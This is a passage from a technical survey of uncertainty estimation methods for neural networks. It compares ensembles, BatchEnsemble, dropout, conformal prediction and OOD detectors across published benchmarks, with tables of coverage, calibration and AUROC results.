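where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and r_i and s_i are short learned vectors. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four members need about 266,000 numbers instead of 1.05 million. Computation does not fall in the same way. Member i's output is (W(s_i ∘ x)) ∘ r_i, so each member has to multiply its own version of the input by the full matrix. Descriptions of BatchEnsemble as needing a "single pass" mean that the members run together in one batch, which can reduce delay on a GPU with spare capacity but leaves the arithmetic at about M·C.

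*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on a software library, reports figures that fit both formulas. In these figures, BatchEnsemble needs four times the computation of a single network, the same as a full ensemble, while a packed ensemble with α = 2 needs almost exactly as much as a single network.

### Does BatchEnsemble behave like an ensemble?

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs. They used four members or dropout passes per method and ran five repetitions. They also tested on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN digits. "Disagreement" in the table is the mutual-information term from the entropy split.

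| | Single network | Dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Calibration error, corrupted | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| Disagreement, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| Disagreement, corrupted | – | 0.088 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Disagreement, SVHN | – | 0.122 | 0.277 | 0.010 |
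| Weights (millions) | 11.17 | 11.17 | 44.71 | 11.22 |
| Training time (minutes) | 15 | 18 | 75 | 61 |

BatchEnsemble was close to the single network on every quality measure, and its members disagreed far less than those of the deep ensemble, even on digits. It avoided almost all of the deep ensemble's extra memory use, but it cut training time by less than a fifth because every member still processed every example.

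The evidence that BatchEnsemble's members are nearly identical comes from a smaller experiment, in which Zamyatin and colleagues trained a network with three small hidden layers on handwritten digits, again with four members. The members almost always predicted the same class on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, and the cosine similarity between their weights was close to 1. They also prove that the weights BatchEnsemble can represent are a vanishingly small fraction of those a full ensemble can represent. This proof is weaker evidence, because a small set of weights can still produce very different functions.

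Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion on five tabular datasets and two time series. With ten members, BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles in accuracy and uncertainty, though on several of the datasets a single network did equally well. On the California housing data, with a test set that included extreme values missing from the training data, BatchEnsemble's average error was about 0.18, like the deep ensemble's, while a single network's was about 0.54. Epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble, so BatchEnsemble's members clearly differed.

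Blørstad and colleagues suggest that weight sharing in image networks makes it hard for the members to diverge, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the result on handwritten digits, where the network had no such sharing. The starting values may be part of the explanation, though neither paper tests this. Blørstad's group started the scaling vectors with random signs, which makes the members' weights almost uncorrelated. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 98% were positive and the members began with a cosine similarity of about 0.64. Zamyatin and colleagues say network size and training time also matter, because the stronger results in the original BatchEnsemble paper came from wider networks trained for much longer.

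The memory saving also depends on network size. On the Adult income dataset, Blørstad and colleagues used networks with layers of only 32 units. BatchEnsemble needed 7,584 parameters, compared with 4,610 for one network and 46,100 for ten. They say BatchEnsemble also reduces prediction time, but they report no timings.

### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains one "student" network to reproduce an ensemble's predictions, which moves computation from prediction to training. For an ensemble of M networks, this takes M + 1 training runs plus M passes over the student's training inputs. Prediction then takes about one pass.

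A student trained only on the ensemble's averaged probabilities loses the members' disagreement. It can instead learn a distribution over the members' predictions, as in the distilled Dirichlet networks described earlier. Another option is Hydra, which Ghanathe and Wilton describe as a single network with several output heads. Training each head to match one member preserves the disagreement but adds a few output layers.

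A student trained only on the original training set gets few examples of disagreement, because the ensemble members mostly agree there. Its loss therefore doesn't force it to reproduce their disagreement at D, where an actual ensemble would still run all its members. Adding unlabelled inputs can help, but only if they resemble the inputs the student will receive in use.

### Disagreement can shrink as networks grow

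Reducing the compute an ensemble needs helps little if its members stop disagreeing. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows how this can happen even without shared weights. If the predictions of separately trained networks have variance v at some input, the average of m networks has variance v/m. Several large ensembles therefore agree with each other much more than their members do, even though the members within each ensemble still disagree. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of up to 12 and compared the groups' averages. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell and the detection of SVHN digits got slightly worse.

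Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already averages many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. In tests with ten simple networks trained on handwritten digits, the networks disagreed less as they became wider, while accuracy hardly changed. But detection of clothing pictures improved slightly, so the disagreement, though smaller, still ranked the inputs well. Kirsch also cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which similar networks got significantly worse at detection on CIFAR-10 as they became wider.

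The experiments on larger networks instead test whether one trained network contains a usable ensemble. Many image classifiers average their features over all parts of the picture before the last layer. Kirsch removed this average from pretrained networks, which gave up to 49 predictions from a single pass of a ResNet. For a ResNet-152, this adds about 1% to the computation. Disagreement among these predictions ranked errors better than the original network's entropy in some tests, but calibration was worse. The results are consistent with hidden averaging but don't prove that it causes the collapse. They also don't show how much separately trained copies of today's largest models still disagree.

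### One larger network or several smaller ones

Most comparisons give an ensemble several times as much computation as the other method. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend matching the two, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with M times the training computation for M networks. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the deep ensemble has 44.7 million weights and the single network has 11.2 million. A fairer comparison would use one ResNet-18 of about twice the width, since doubling the width roughly quadruples both the weights and the computation. By the same rule, M networks of width w/√M take about as much computation as one network of width w.

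Whether several narrow networks predict better than one wide network depends on how much of their error is bias and how much is variance. For squared error, averaging M networks whose random errors are independent divides their variance by M but leaves their shared bias unchanged. If each narrow network has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1, averaging four of them gives an expected error of 0.5 + 1/4 = 0.75. A wide network with a squared bias of 0.3 has a lower expected error only if its variance is below 0.45. Lobacheva and colleagues (2020), whom Zamyatin and colleagues cite on equal budgets, found that one large network can do worse than several medium-sized ones with the same total number of parameters.

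Making a single network larger does not reliably improve its calibration either. Ghanathe and Wilton trained ResNets of four depths on CIFAR-10. The deepest was the most accurate on clean images, at 89%, but its calibration error on corrupted images was 0.43, compared with 0.25 for the next smaller network. That smaller network was also slightly more accurate on the corrupted images. These were all very small networks, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

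The budget can also be used for a different kind of method. Ibrahim and colleagues compared detectors of unfamiliar heart diseases under fixed energy limits. On an ordinary processor, the Deep SVDD filter had the highest average AUROC at every limit they tested. On a specialized processor for neural networks, it still had the highest average at 1 mJ, but dropout scored slightly higher at 10 and 100 mJ.

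## Regression comparisons of coverage, width and error ranking

For regression, the most direct way to compare the families is to give them the same data and coverage target. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) does this for sampling-based methods, interval methods and Gaussian processes. It uses ten datasets of 135 to about 52,000 examples, each split at random 50 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The networks have one hidden layer of 64 units, and the target is 90% coverage. The paper then repeats the experiments with a conformal step, for which it holds back half of the training data.

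The table gives the lowest and highest average coverage across the datasets.

| Method | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, spread only | 30.9–96.2% | 89.7–91.3% |
| Dropout with a learned variance | 86.5–100% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Deep ensemble of five, with learned variances | 88.4–99.5% | 89.3–90.9% |
| Quantile network | 80.7–99.7% | 89.9–90.4% |
| Gaussian process (eight datasets) | 78.2–92.8% | 85.9–90.2% |

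The two dropout methods differ mainly in whether the network also outputs a variance, so most of plain dropout's shortfall comes from not modelling the noise in the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found the same with ensembles of networks that output only a single number.

Calibration brought coverage close to 90% in nearly every case. The exception is the Gaussian process on Naval, a dataset about ship engines, where coverage was 85.9%. With almost 4,800 calibration cases and 50 repetitions, a gap of four percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. A numerical or software problem is more likely, especially because the Gaussian process fitted this dataset almost perfectly.

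Calibration's effect on width depended on the model's initial coverage. On a dataset of power-plant output, with target values scaled to a standard deviation of 1, dropout's ranges widened from 0.20 to 0.76 and its coverage rose from 35% to 90%. On a dataset of concrete strength, the deep ensemble already covered 93% with an average width of 1.19. After calibration, its width rose to 1.32 and its coverage fell to 89%, because its networks had trained on half as much data. When Dewolf and colleagues held back a quarter of the training data for calibration instead of half, the ranges became 7% narrower on average with no significant change in coverage. Using the same data for training and calibration sharply reduced coverage for some models.

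No method was best overall. On two heavily skewed datasets about comments on Facebook and blog posts, the methods with a Gaussian variance output covered 96–97% of true values, but their intervals were about a hundred times wider than those of other methods. On a dataset of pupils' test results, every calibrated method had the right coverage and a width between 3.0 and 3.1. An interval that ignored the inputs would need a width of about 3.2, so the calibrated intervals were valid but gave almost no information about individual pupils.

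### Twelve methods under increasing shift

Random splits make the test cases exchangeable with the calibration cases, so conformal calibration is bound to work on them if the software is correct. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets where this condition held and where it failed. The coverage target was 95%, and they ran each experiment five times in three settings:

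- **In distribution**, the test cases are a random sample from the training conditions.
- **Soft shift** keeps some overlap, but the test set has more cases from one end of a physical variable, such as hotter hours at a power plant.
- **Hard shift** tests the models on conditions with little or no training data. Five datasets require extrapolation, for example to concrete older than 28 days after training on younger concrete. In the other two, the inputs look mostly familiar but their relation to the answer changes. One has a new type of engine fault, and the other has an air-quality sensor that stays in use through the winter.

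The table shows average coverage over the datasets. Widths are fractions of the full range of answers, and CQR is conformalized quantile regression.

| Method | In distribution | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
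| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees with a Gaussian output) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted-tree quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Split conformal, boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| CQR, boosted trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
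| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted CQR, boosted trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, answered cases only | 0.36 |

On in-distribution data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of answers on every dataset, and the variational network, dropout and the deep ensemble covered at least 92%. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always answer. Averaged over these methods, coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the other two.

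The in-distribution conformal results depended on how the data was split. The engine dataset contains many measurements of each engine, and Lawal and colleagues kept all measurements of an engine in either the training set or the calibration set. When they split individual measurements at random instead, coverage on new engines fell by up to six percentage points and the ranges became 10–30% narrower. The models had been trained on other measurements of the calibration engines, so their calibration errors were too small.

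Only four of the 12 methods are neural networks: the variational network, dropout, the deep ensemble and the quantile network. The conformal methods wrap boosted trees or a Gaussian process, so their failures don't show how a conformalized network would extrapolate. NGBoost, the only distributional method, also uses trees. The benchmark has no evidential network, mixture density network or single network with a variance output. It also has no method that measures distance in a network's feature space, although the Gaussian processes use distance between raw inputs. For neural networks, the benchmark therefore covers only sampling and one interval method.

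Lawal and colleagues also ranked the methods by Winkler score, which adds 40 times the size of any miss to the width of each range, so lower scores are better. A Friedman test of whether some methods rank consistently higher across datasets detected no difference on in-distribution data (p = 0.23), under soft shift (p = 0.24) or under hard shift (p = 0.63). They describe the rankings as dissolving under hard shift, but the test hadn't detected consistent rankings in the other two settings either. With only seven datasets, it could miss sizeable differences in all three.

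### Why the ranges became too narrow

Coverage failed mostly where the predictions got worse. Across the 77 combinations of method and dataset, the rank correlation between the growth in error and the loss of coverage was 0.74. A prediction interval that stays the same width while errors triple will miss many more true values, and the cause of insufficient widening differed by type of model.

**Tree-based methods** predict a constant beyond the last value at which a tree splits. On a dataset of building heating loads, the models were trained on glazing ratios up to 25% and tested at 40%, where the average load was 25.4 kWh/m². The quantile forest and CQR predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. The intervals from tree-based methods contained only 2–4% of the true loads, with or without conformal calibration. Calibration did not help because it set the interval width using buildings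 for which the predictions were right.

Gaussian processes give wider intervals farther from the data, which explains their higher coverage. How much the intervals widen depends on the correlation function. With the default function, they covered every answer in the ship-engine data but were on average twice as wide as the full range of answers.

**Deep ensembles** continued the heating trend better, predicting 24.5. Their ranges also tended to be wider where their errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets, compared with about 0 for split conformal prediction and 0.22–0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods. Average coverage was still only 60%, because the members disagreed more on the harder cases but not enough to reach the nominal 95%. If the errors were Gaussian, ranges that cover 60% would need to be about 2.3 times as wide to cover 95%.

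Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling might recover some of the ensemble's coverage, but note that they did not test whether a factor fitted on data from the training conditions would work. Their other results make this doubtful. The ensemble covered 96% in distribution against a target of 95%, so a factor fitted there would be close to 1 and barely change the ranges. The conformal Gaussian process, which applies this kind of factor to a Gaussian process's standard deviation, raised average coverage under hard shift only from 70% to 75%. Finding the missing factor of two or three would require some labelled cases from the new conditions.

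### Abstaining under shift

Weighted CQR abstains by returning an infinite range when too few calibration cases resemble the new input. Under hard shift, its abstention rate was 85% on average and 98% in the extrapolation datasets. This is reasonable because the calibration data contain no errors from the new region.

It also abstained often under soft shift, where the method's assumptions mostly hold. The cause was the effective size of the calibration set,

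(Σ_j w_j)² / Σ_j w_j²,

where w_j is the weight of calibration case j. For example, if one case has weight 10 and 99 others have weight 0.1, the set is worth only about four equally weighted cases. Weighted CQR abstained on 76% of cases in the yacht dataset, where the effective size was 7, and on at most 1% in the four datasets where it was above 120. An ordinary conformal method with a 95% target needs at least 19 calibration cases for a finite range, so frequent abstention at an effective size of 7 is unsurprising. Better estimates of the weights would not have helped. Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights for six datasets, and using them raised the average abstention rate slightly, from 26% to 28%.

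Under hard shift, weighted CQR answered about eight concrete cases per run, and its intervals covered 67% of them. It covered 97% of the engine cases and 95% of the air-quality cases it answered, but no guarantee applied, because weighting cannot correct for a change in how the inputs relate to the target.

Clipping, which limits the largest weights, is one way to reduce abstention. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) tests it with a small neural network on the Communities and Crime dataset, using four shifts in the communities' racial makeup. A low limit gave some of the narrowest ranges in three of the shifts. But in the shift based on the Black population, only ordinary weighting and clipping with a high limit avoided severe undercoverage. Clipping can produce useful finite ranges, though the user has to choose how much protection against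 undercoverage to give up.

### Tuning without data from the new conditions

Lawal and colleagues tuned the methods using only data from the training conditions, as an engineer would have to before deployment. For each method, they kept the setting with the best Winkler score on held-out training data. The rank correlation between improvement on the held-out data and improvement on the test data was 0.33 in distribution, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned setting beat the default in 49% of runs.

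The average hides large changes in both directions. Tuning replaced the conformal Gaussian process's default correlation function with one that fitted the training conditions better. The model's coverage under hard shift then fell from 100% to 54% on the ship-engine data but rose from 25% to 72% on the heating data. Many correlation functions fit the same training data but behave differently beyond it, so validation on familiar cases cannot show which one will extrapolate well.

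### Rankings that change with the training sample

Even without a deliberate shift, the best method can depend on which examples happen to be in the training set. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured this on five datasets with six methods: a single network with a variance output, dropout, SWAG, a variational network, a deep ensemble and conformal prediction. Training sizes ranged from 30 to 500 examples, with a lower maximum where the dataset was too small. At each size, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each and scored it on a fixed test set.

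Their statistical model describes the score of method m on training set i as

score_{m,i} = μ_m + γ_i + ε_{m,i}.

Here μ_m is the method's average score, γ_i is the effect of an easy or difficult training set on every method, and ε_{m,i} is the remaining variation, whose size can differ between methods. Fitting this model gives a probability that one method has a better average than another. The table shows the probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than the deep ensemble.

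| Training examples | Synthetic | Energy (heating load) | Concrete | Kin8nm (robot arm) | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

On Energy, the probability falls from 1.000 at 50 examples to 0.019 at 200. These figures measure confidence in the direction of a difference, even a very small one. At 200 examples, the average CRPS was 0.095 for dropout and 0.090 for the ensemble, with standard deviations between training sets of 0.010 and 0.012. If the two scores varied independently, a researcher with one training set of this size would still find dropout better about 37% of the time.

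Zhan and colleagues make a similar calculation for the synthetic data. At 50 examples, they are certain that dropout is better on average, but it would do better in only 72% of new experiments. Coverage also varied between training sets, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points for dropout and 16.9 for SWAG. Chavare's comparison of dropout and an ensemble in crash simulation used a single training set of 85 examples, which is within the range where such reversals occur.

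The training procedure may explain part of the ensemble's weak results. On the synthetic data with 500 examples, the ensemble's 90% ranges covered only 56% of answers, and the single network's covered 4%. Zhan and colleagues report that the single network's predicted variance collapsed during training. The ensemble consists of the same kind of network, so its members' variances probably collapsed too, while dropout gave some protection against overfitting. On concrete strength, Dewolf and colleagues' ensemble covered 93% before any calibration, whereas Zhan and colleagues' ensemble, with 500 examples, covered 39%.

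The test set may be another reason for the low coverage on Concrete, where conformal prediction's coverage fell from 93% with 50 examples to 59% with 500. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that its coverage varies between datasets, but its average coverage should stay near 90% if the training and test cases are exchangeable. For the synthetic data, they used the last 30% of the examples as the test set. If they did the same for Concrete, and the rows of that file are not in random order, the test cases would differ systematically from the training cases. More training data would then reduce errors on the calibration cases and narrow the ranges, but errors on the test cases would stay large, so coverage would fall. The average CRPS on Concrete also barely improved between 100 and 500 examples for dropout, the ensemble or conformal prediction. If this explanation is right, the Concrete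 column of the table compares the methods under an unintended distribution shift.

### Uncertainty from the length of a direction

Coverage and width say little about whether a method can pick out its own worst predictions. Choi and colleagues designed hyperspherical confidence mapping with this in mind. It applies to answers that are vectors, and it separates each answer y into a length R and a direction d, where d has length 1. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The network outputs an estimate of each, R̂ and d̂, and predicts R̂·d̂. Nothing forces d̂ to have a length of exactly 1, and the uncertainty score measures the departure:

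u = R̂ · | ‖d̂‖ − 1 |.

The idea works because the average of different unit vectors is shorter than 1. Suppose the answer at some input is (3, 4) half the time and (4, 3) the other half. A network trained on squared error learns the average direction, (0.7, 0.7), whose length is 0.99. The prediction is (3.5, 3.5) and the score is 0.05.

Choi and colleagues prove that the score is a lower bound on the error when the predicted length R̂ is accurate. The true direction has length 1, so it must be at least | ‖d̂‖ − 1 | away from d̂, and multiplying this distance by R̂ converts it into the units of the answer. A high score therefore implies a large error, but the error can also be large when the score is low. In the example, the error is 0.71, which is 14 times the score. They also derive an estimate of the noise, √(R̂²·|1 − ‖d̂‖²| / (D − 1)), where D is the number of outputs. In the example,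 this estimate is 0.71, which matches the error.

The method misses uncertainty when the answer vectors differ only in length. If the answer is equally often (3, 4) and (6, 8), the direction is always (0.6, 0.8) and the ideal score is zero, although predicting the average always misses by 2.5. This matters most for regression with one output, where Choi and colleagues duplicate the answer to get a vector (y, y). All positive answers then have the same direction. At C, where the answers are −5 and +5, the directions cancel and the score is high. At A and B, the score would be near zero if the mean is far enough from zero that the noise never changes the sign. In Choi and colleagues' one-dimensional demonstration, the estimate followed the noise closely, but the noise was often large enough to change the sign. At D, no training example fixes the length of d̂, so the score depends on how the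 network extrapolates.

### Good ranking with poor calibration

In the depth-estimation test mentioned earlier, Choi and colleagues used photographs of indoor scenes and added noise of random strength to the test images. The table gives the results after they multiplied each method's uncertainties by a single factor. The correlations are between uncertainty and actual error.

| | Evidential network | Dropout | Ensemble | Hyperspherical mapping |
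|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rank correlation | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Errors within 2 stated units (target 95%) | 92.5% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| Errors within 3 stated units (target 99.7%) | 98.8% | 96.5% | 97.6% | 91.7% |
| Binned calibration error | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.184 | 0.216 |
| Average prediction error | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.123 | 0.149 |

Hyperspherical mapping ranked errors best, with a modest lead over the ensemble in rank correlation, but it was the worst calibrated. Its predictions were also the least accurate, with an average error 25% higher than dropout's. Choi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to predicting length and direction separately, since small mistakes in both can compound.

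The calibration error of 0.216 is larger than the average prediction error of 0.149. Reporting zero uncertainty for every image would have scored better on this measure, because the calibration error would then equal the average prediction error. The stated uncertainty must therefore have been far too high for some groups of images. It was also far too low for others, since 8.3% of errors were more than three times the stated uncertainty. No single multiplier could correct both, even though the uncertainties were ordered fairly well. The ensemble had the same problem to a lesser degree.

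The correlations also depend on how much each model's errors vary. Each method ranks its own errors, and a model that handles noisy images badly makes a wide range of errors, which may be easier to rank. In a test on six standard datasets with heavy noise added to the inputs, for example, hyperspherical mapping had the highest rank correlation of the four methods on four datasets and the largest prediction error on four. On power-plant output, its rank correlation was the highest at 0.97, but its average error was eight times the evidential network's.

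Hyperspherical mapping did better on data from a semiconductor factory, where the task was to predict 25 measurements of the holes etched in a wafer from a spectrum of reflected light. Its rank correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.12 for the ensemble, and its calibration error of 2.31 was close to the best, 2.26. Its average prediction error was 15% higher than the ensemble's. Choi and colleagues ran all of these comparisons themselves. Samsung funded the work and employs four of the six authors. The factory data are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test where the method did best.

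## Classification comparisons of error rejection and OOD detection

Classification benchmarks usually set three tasks: ranking wrong answers above right ones, ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, and stating probabilities that match frequencies. These tasks can have different winners even on the same images. Suppose a classifier sees 100 photographs and gets 90 right:

- 60 are clear pictures of familiar kinds, and all 60 answers are right.
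- 20 are familiar but ambiguous, and 10 answers are right.
- 20 show familiar objects in falling snow, which the training set did not contain, and all 20 answers are right.

Three simple scores then perform as follows, with ties counted as half.

| Score | AUROC for errors | AUROC for unfamiliar images | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, high only for ambiguous images | 0.94 | 0.38 | depends on the stated probabilities |
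| Distance, high only for snowy images | 0.39 | 1.00 | does not apply |
| "90% sure" for every image | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the snowy pictures showed objects of unknown classes instead, every answer on them would be wrong, and rejecting errors would require both entropy and distance. Ray and Srivastava cite Xia and Bouganis, who found this conflict in practice. Many detectors that beat softmax confidence at finding unfamiliar inputs were worse than it at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones. Xia and Bouganis therefore keep softmax confidence and add a second signal.

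### Ensembles under increasing corruption

Much of the preference for ensembles under distribution shift goes back to an early benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained networks on images, text and online advertising data and tested them on increasingly altered inputs. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. The methods they compared included a plain softmax network, temperature scaling, dropout, a variational network and a deep ensemble of ten networks.

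Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the distortion grew. Under mild distortion the methods had similarly low calibration errors, but under strong distortion the ensemble had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy. Temperature scaling still improved on the plain network, but its calibration error rose significantly with the distortion.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble performed better because it was larger. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion. The wider networks needed about four times the original computation and the ensemble ten times, but five members gave most of the ensemble's gain, so the comparison is reasonably close.

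Other methods outperformed the ensemble on some measures. On handwritten digits, the variational network was the least accurate on ordinary test images but had the best Brier score when images were strongly rotated or shifted. When CIFAR-10 networks received SVHN digits, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, despite its poor calibration on corrupted images. However, good detection also requires lower entropy on familiar images.

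### Natural shifts and pretrained networks

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) replaced artificial distortions with shifts that occur in real applications. They used six datasets from the WILDS collection, which includes satellite images, wildlife photographs and online comments. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on five of the six.

Seligmann and colleagues also trained several SWAG, dropout or variational networks separately and drew samples from each. These combinations were generally significantly more accurate and better calibrated than a single network of the same type. But ensembles of fine-tuned large language models did poorly at classifying text, possibly because the members all start from the same pretrained weights and end up too similar. On this task, a variational last layer was much more accurate than the other methods, and SWAG was the best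 calibrated.

Izmailov and colleagues found that a deep ensemble was closer to their reference posterior samples than a variational network was. Using the same samples, Seligmann and colleagues found that newer methods built around a single solution were closer than a deep ensemble, and that ensembles of those methods were closer still.

To show the direction of miscalibration, they used a signed calibration error,

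sECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (accuracy_b − confidence_b).

A positive value means the model is mostly underconfident. The sum simplifies to overall accuracy minus average confidence, so it doesn't depend on the bins. However, overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Seligmann and colleagues found that its absolute value was usually close to the ordinary calibration error, because most models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions.

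### Error rejection on ImageNet

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on 13 tasks. On ImageNet, they ran each method five times with the same pretrained ResNet-50, leaving out DUQ because it was unstable. Most methods distinguished errors from correct predictions about as well as the plain softmax network, with AUROCs within 0.014 of that network's.

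Two evidential methods ranked errors considerably better but were less accurate. Their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers left after rejection, averaged over all rejection rates. On this measure, every method except Mahalanobis distance scored above 0.91, and only a few beat the plain network. A classifier can raise its AUROC for detecting errors by making extra mistakes that are easy to spot, which doesn't help a user who wants correct answers.

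Different methods did best on calibration. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained last-layer weights, ranked errors no better than the plain network but were much better calibrated. Both use held-out data to adjust their probabilities. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that scores for error rejection and calibration are close to saturation. They cite similar findings by Galil and colleagues (2023), who compared 523 ImageNet classifiers with different architectures.

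On ImageNet, the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers stayed almost constant as corruption reduced accuracy to below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell with accuracy. Even when AUROC is constant, the accepted answers become less reliable as accuracy falls, because a fixed cutoff lets more errors through when most answers are wrong. The order of the methods also changed with the dataset, and the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results was 0.5 or less for nine of the 13 tasks.

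### Detecting unfamiliar images with CIFAR-10 networks

Choi and colleagues tested OOD detection on six image collections, using the standard OpenOOD protocol. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet count as near OOD because their photographs are similar to the training images. The other four, which contain handwritten digits, SVHN digits, textures and scenes, count as far OOD. The table averages their results for each collection.

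| Method | AUROC, all six | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.926 | 31.1% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.909 | 30.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.896 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 41.0% |
| Hyperspherical mapping with mixup | 0.895 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 42.1% |
| Energy score | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.894 | 40.7% |
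| Dropout | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.900 | 36.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.881 | 0.867 | 0.887 | 37.2% |

The nearest-neighbor average differs slightly from the two that Choi and colleagues print, 0.910 and 0.913.

Nearest neighbors did best on the far collections, and the ensemble did best on the near ones. The ensemble also had the lowest average false-positive rate. Its rate was well below that of nearest neighbors on the near collections (36% against 43%) and only slightly above it on the far ones (27% against 25%). Mahalanobis distance had a higher average AUROC than softmax confidence but also a higher false-positive rate.

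Average scores can hide severe failures on individual collections. The fDBD score, which is based on distance to the classifier's decision boundary, matched the ensemble on the near collections with an AUROC of 0.889, but reached only 0.573 on textures, slightly better than chance. A benchmark with more near collections would therefore favor different methods.

The training method also affected the results. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions. It lowered the energy score's average AUROC from 0.887 to 0.734 and softmax confidence's from 0.881 to 0.844, but raised nearest neighbors' to 0.928 and Mahalanobis distance's to 0.913. The energy score probably fell because it relies on familiar images having large class scores, which blended labels discourage.

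With mixup, dropout's AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.866, but its false-positive rate improved from 36.4% to 24.7%, the lowest of any method. Choi and colleagues used mixup only with their own method in their main comparison. When every method used it, hyperspherical mapping reached an AUROC of 0.903, still behind nearest neighbors, Mahalanobis distance and the ensemble (0.912).

### Detection at ImageNet scale

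Mucsányi and colleagues found a different order on ImageNet, but their test also differed. They mixed ordinary images with corrupted versions at the second of five severity levels. Mahalanobis distance did best, but it was the only method they had tuned on those corruptions, and its advantage vanished at the third level. DDU, which also uses feature density, did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. Because the corrupted images still show familiar classes, this result is weak evidence of how well the methods detect new kinds of object.

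Ray and Srivastava cite a 2019 comparison by Roady and colleagues in which the best detector also depended on the dataset. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input, did best on ImageNet, while Mahalanobis distance and a method called OpenMax did best on a large collection of scenes. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Fort and colleagues (2021) showing that strong pretrained features can greatly improve detection, especially for near OOD. Some differences between published scores may therefore come from the features.

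### Do the two uncertainty scores measure different things?

Many methods report separate aleatoric and epistemic scores so that a user can tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this separation by applying the entropy split to 12 methods that produce several predictions or a distribution over them. On ImageNet, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

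Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is genuine, since ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and the network has learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45, by comparing the models' epistemic scores with disagreement among human labelers. This estimate may be too low, because the comparison could hardly have produced a much higher figure. Even when the aim was to predict human disagreement, almost every method's best score had a correlation with it of between 0.37 and 0.46.

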